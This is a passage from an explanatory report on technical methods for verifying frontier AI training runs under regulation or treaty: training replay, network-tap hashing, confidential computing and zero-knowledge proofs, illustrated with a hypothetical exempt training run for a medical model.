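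*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown would be much larger for one common way of dividing a model between chips, because the settings that make that method repeatable cut communication speed by 64% to 89%.

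*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is the largest working demonstration for language model training. Its software records a compact fingerprint of the model at every step and replays about 1% of the steps. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the software slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. It detected nearly all cases in which someone had swapped in enough undeclared data to corrupt a model.

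Liu and Sharma built their scheme for a research leaderboard, and two of its assumptions would trouble a treaty body. The verifier needs the model's full starting state, which would reveal the size and shape of its layers. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot alter a piece of scrambled software running on the developer's own machines. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but a state has far more resources for reverse-engineering software.

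### Who owns the checking computers?

Re-running code requires a computer that can read it, so Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides can physically guard. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart called such shared facilities "a tall order" and estimated that partial re-running was one to five years away.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that does not need a computer everyone trusts. Devices on the data centre's cables hash the traffic passing through, and only the hashes leave the building. When the verifier questions some of the hashes, the developer feeds the original data into three isolated groups of computers on its own site. The developer trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All three groups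 repeat the work, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match.

The only parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The developer receives a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so it can check that no secrets are leaving. A machine built to cheat could still send a one-bit signal by causing a disagreement. Cankaya would limit how many such disagreements the parties tolerate before they investigate.

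Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed design for the cable devices in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet built one. The devices would monitor what enters and leaves a data centre, so they could not directly stop a secret training run inside, but they would make it hard to get the finished model out.

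### Confidential computing

Confidential computing would let a verifier use evidence from the developer's own chips to check which program they ran. The chip keeps a program and its data in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key built in at the factory. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public information to confirm that a particular program ran on a genuine chip.

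The hash is useful only if the verifier knows which program it belongs to. Northlight and the regulator could agree on a public checking program that reads Northlight's private settings, compares them with a rule and prints "yes" or "no". The regulator would see the checking program and the answer but never the settings.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature. It may be good enough for a national regulator checking a company that has a reputation to lose. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and researchers have broken secure hardware from several manufacturers. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its protections. A developer has that kind of access, so Shavit would add physical inspections to look for damage.

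Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American chip, and an American official has little reason to trust one from Huawei. Cankaya points out that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a new chip designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

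### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Northlight might prove that it knows a set of parameters that gives a certain test score, without revealing the parameters. The verifier relies on mathematics, so it does not need to trust the maker of the computer that produced the proof.

These proofs depend on ways to check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose Northlight claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and checks whether:

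$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If the tables have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the full multiplication takes a trillion individual multiplications, while the check takes about 300 million. A false *C* will almost certainly fail the check if *r* comes from a large enough range. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first commits to the tables, and random masks stop the check from revealing them.

Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that a finished model produced a particular answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and makes each step depend on the ones before. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) defined the problem, called general-purpose methods extremely impractical, and produced a working proof for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) introduced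 what it presented as the first such proof for deep learning, and the systems Kaizen and ZKAudit followed.

The table gives reported resource requirements. Two of the systems, VeriLoRA and zkLLM, handle language models but prove much less than a full training run. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the final entry and for the figures for Garg and colleagues, ZKAudit and Kaizen. The zkDL figure comes from Liu and Sharma, the VeriLoRA figure from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and the zkLLM figure from Cankaya.

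| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| ZKAudit | One training step of an image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image model | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | Under a second |
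| VeriLoRA | One training step that changes only a small add-on | 13 billion | 4 minutes |
| zkLLM | One pass of text through a finished model | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 2 minutes, estimated from tests of its parts |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of a million steps would take 28 years. At zkDL's speed, it would take less than 12 days, though for a model with a thousandth as many parameters as Northlight's medical model. Software can combine the proofs of separate steps into a single certificate, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, but somebody still has to compute each proof first.

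Baker and colleagues estimated that producing a proof of a large training run would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the run itself. Northlight's medical model takes 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, so the proof would take 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the compute Northlight used for its largest model.

Most of these systems also fail to hide the method. They hide the data and the parameters, but the verifier needs to know the calculation being proved. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training process, often a trade secret, is effectively written into the public part of the proof. Northlight would have to publish its gating rule to prove that it had used the rule.

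Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by leaving out the training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the model is fixed before the questions arrive, the developer cannot train it on them. This is useful for checking capability claims, but it does not show how the developer trained the model, and it requires the architecture to be public.

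*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to checking a method. Its proof fails if the developer changes a declared setting, skips an update or exceeds a quota for a type of data. The verifier sees only hashes, budgets and confirmation that the developer followed the policy. But the system covers only fine-tuning that changes a small part of a model.

### An exempt training run

Suppose a treaty body gives Northlight an exemption to train its medical model. The run must follow an approved recipe and use no more than 7 × 10²² FLOP. The dense model has 10 billion parameters and will train on a trillion tokens. Northlight doesn't want to reveal the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the parameters), the exact shape of the layers or the data mix.

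The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is the closest match, because it keeps the description of the training procedure private. They propose it for checking compute limits and claims such as "no reinforcement learning". Checking against a whitelist would extend the same idea.

1. The treaty body publishes a program that reads a description of a training procedure and decides whether it matches an approved recipe, with each setting inside a permitted range.
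2. Northlight writes its description and keeps it. It files one hash that covers the description, the data, the model's starting parameters and the compute limit.
3. The body picks random items from the hashed dataset. Northlight runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the hidden description.
4. During training, Northlight's chips hash parts of the calculation at every step. Devices that the body has installed on the network cables separately hash the traffic between servers, so Northlight cannot invent a run that never happened.
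5. The body picks steps to examine. Northlight loads the saved parameters for each one, repeats the step and proves that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct. With 4,605 numbers, an error affecting at least 1% of them has only about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of escaping.
6. Each proof updates a running total of compute and shows that it is still below the limit.

The last step uses a simple sum. If *F*(*t*) is the total after step *t*, and each step uses *F*step, then the proof must show that:

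$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}} \quad \text{and} \quad F(t) \le 7 \times 10^{22}$$

If Northlight trains on 4 million tokens per step, each step takes 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the run reaches 6 × 10²² FLOP after 250,000 steps. Northlight could continue for about 41,700 more steps before it could no longer produce a valid proof.

The body would learn that the run followed some approved recipe and stayed under the limit, along with the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. The learning rate and the data would stay hidden, but anyone could work out the batch size. The running total is public in this design and would rise by 2.4 × 10¹⁷ with each step. Dividing that by six times the 10 billion parameters gives 4 million tokens per step. The batch size is not a very valuable secret, but Northlight could hide it by proving only that the total was below the limit, without publishing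 the total or the number of steps.

The hashed description needs the same protection as the bare parameter count. It is a structured list of settings, many of them easy to guess, so a patient rival could test combinations against the hash. The description includes the random seeds that control the training run, which would make guessing harder if they were long and secret. Adding a separate random value before hashing would be safer.

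The body also needs a rule for the starting parameters. If Northlight started with a model already trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the counter would still start at zero. Requiring random starting parameters, generated in an agreed way, would close this gap. Data written by a forbidden teacher model would be harder to detect.

### How close is this to working?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3 405B. They avoid the huge cost of earlier systems by having ordinary chips do the work and proving only small random samples of it. The design also checks the rounded arithmetic that chips perform, whereas earlier systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and so prove a slightly different calculation.

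These estimates are for a system that does not exist yet. The paper predicts a usable prototype in about three years and lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a training step, in which the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. The paper claims that nobody has done this for a model of a million parameters or more, which seems to conflict with Kaizen and zkDL. Perhaps the claim refers only to the arithmetic the chips actually use. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it could not check Northlight's main model.

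For the medical model, a treaty body could use a cruder check in 2026. Northlight could file the hash of its code before training and use a published recipe. Afterwards, inspectors could load the code and some saved steps onto an isolated computer at Northlight's site, run the checking program and take away only the answer. They could also check the compute total against chip hours. Both sides would have to trust the isolated computer, which is reasonable between a company and its own regulator but much less so between the United States and China.

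*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. A rule on methods is among the harder cases, because the verifier has to determine what the chips calculated as well as how much.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Northlight could follow an approved recipe and still train a dangerous model, for instance by including detailed data on making viruses more infectious. Baker and colleagues stress that complying with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificates as a general guarantee of safety.

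Someone also has to write the rule as a program, and a developer could exploit a gap in that program and still produce a valid proof. Secrecy makes such a gap harder to notice, because no official reads the methods that pass. Publishing the checking program would at least let outsiders look for mistakes.

A proof about one training run cannot rule out another run on undeclared chips. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead describes protocols for showing that a data centre did no frontier training at all. They rely on a property that the ordinary use of models has and frontier training lacks. The protocols would let the data centre's owner keep customers' work confidential, but they could not find an undeclared data centre.

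A check can fail for innocent reasons, such as Cankaya's example of a cosmic ray changing one bit in a computer's memory. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but a treaty body couldn't deter cheating if it always accepted a technical excuse. The parties would need to test the system for ordinary faults first and agree on how much more a developer must reveal when something doesn't match. In a serious dispute, the developer might have to show an inspector the method.

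A regulator that checks a method without seeing it also learns nothing about how it works. The check is enough to enforce a compute limit, but it doesn't help the regulator decide whether the limit is still low enough. For that decision, Northlight could instead prove how much compute it used and how its model scored on a test, and the regulator could use both figures to estimate the gain in efficiency.
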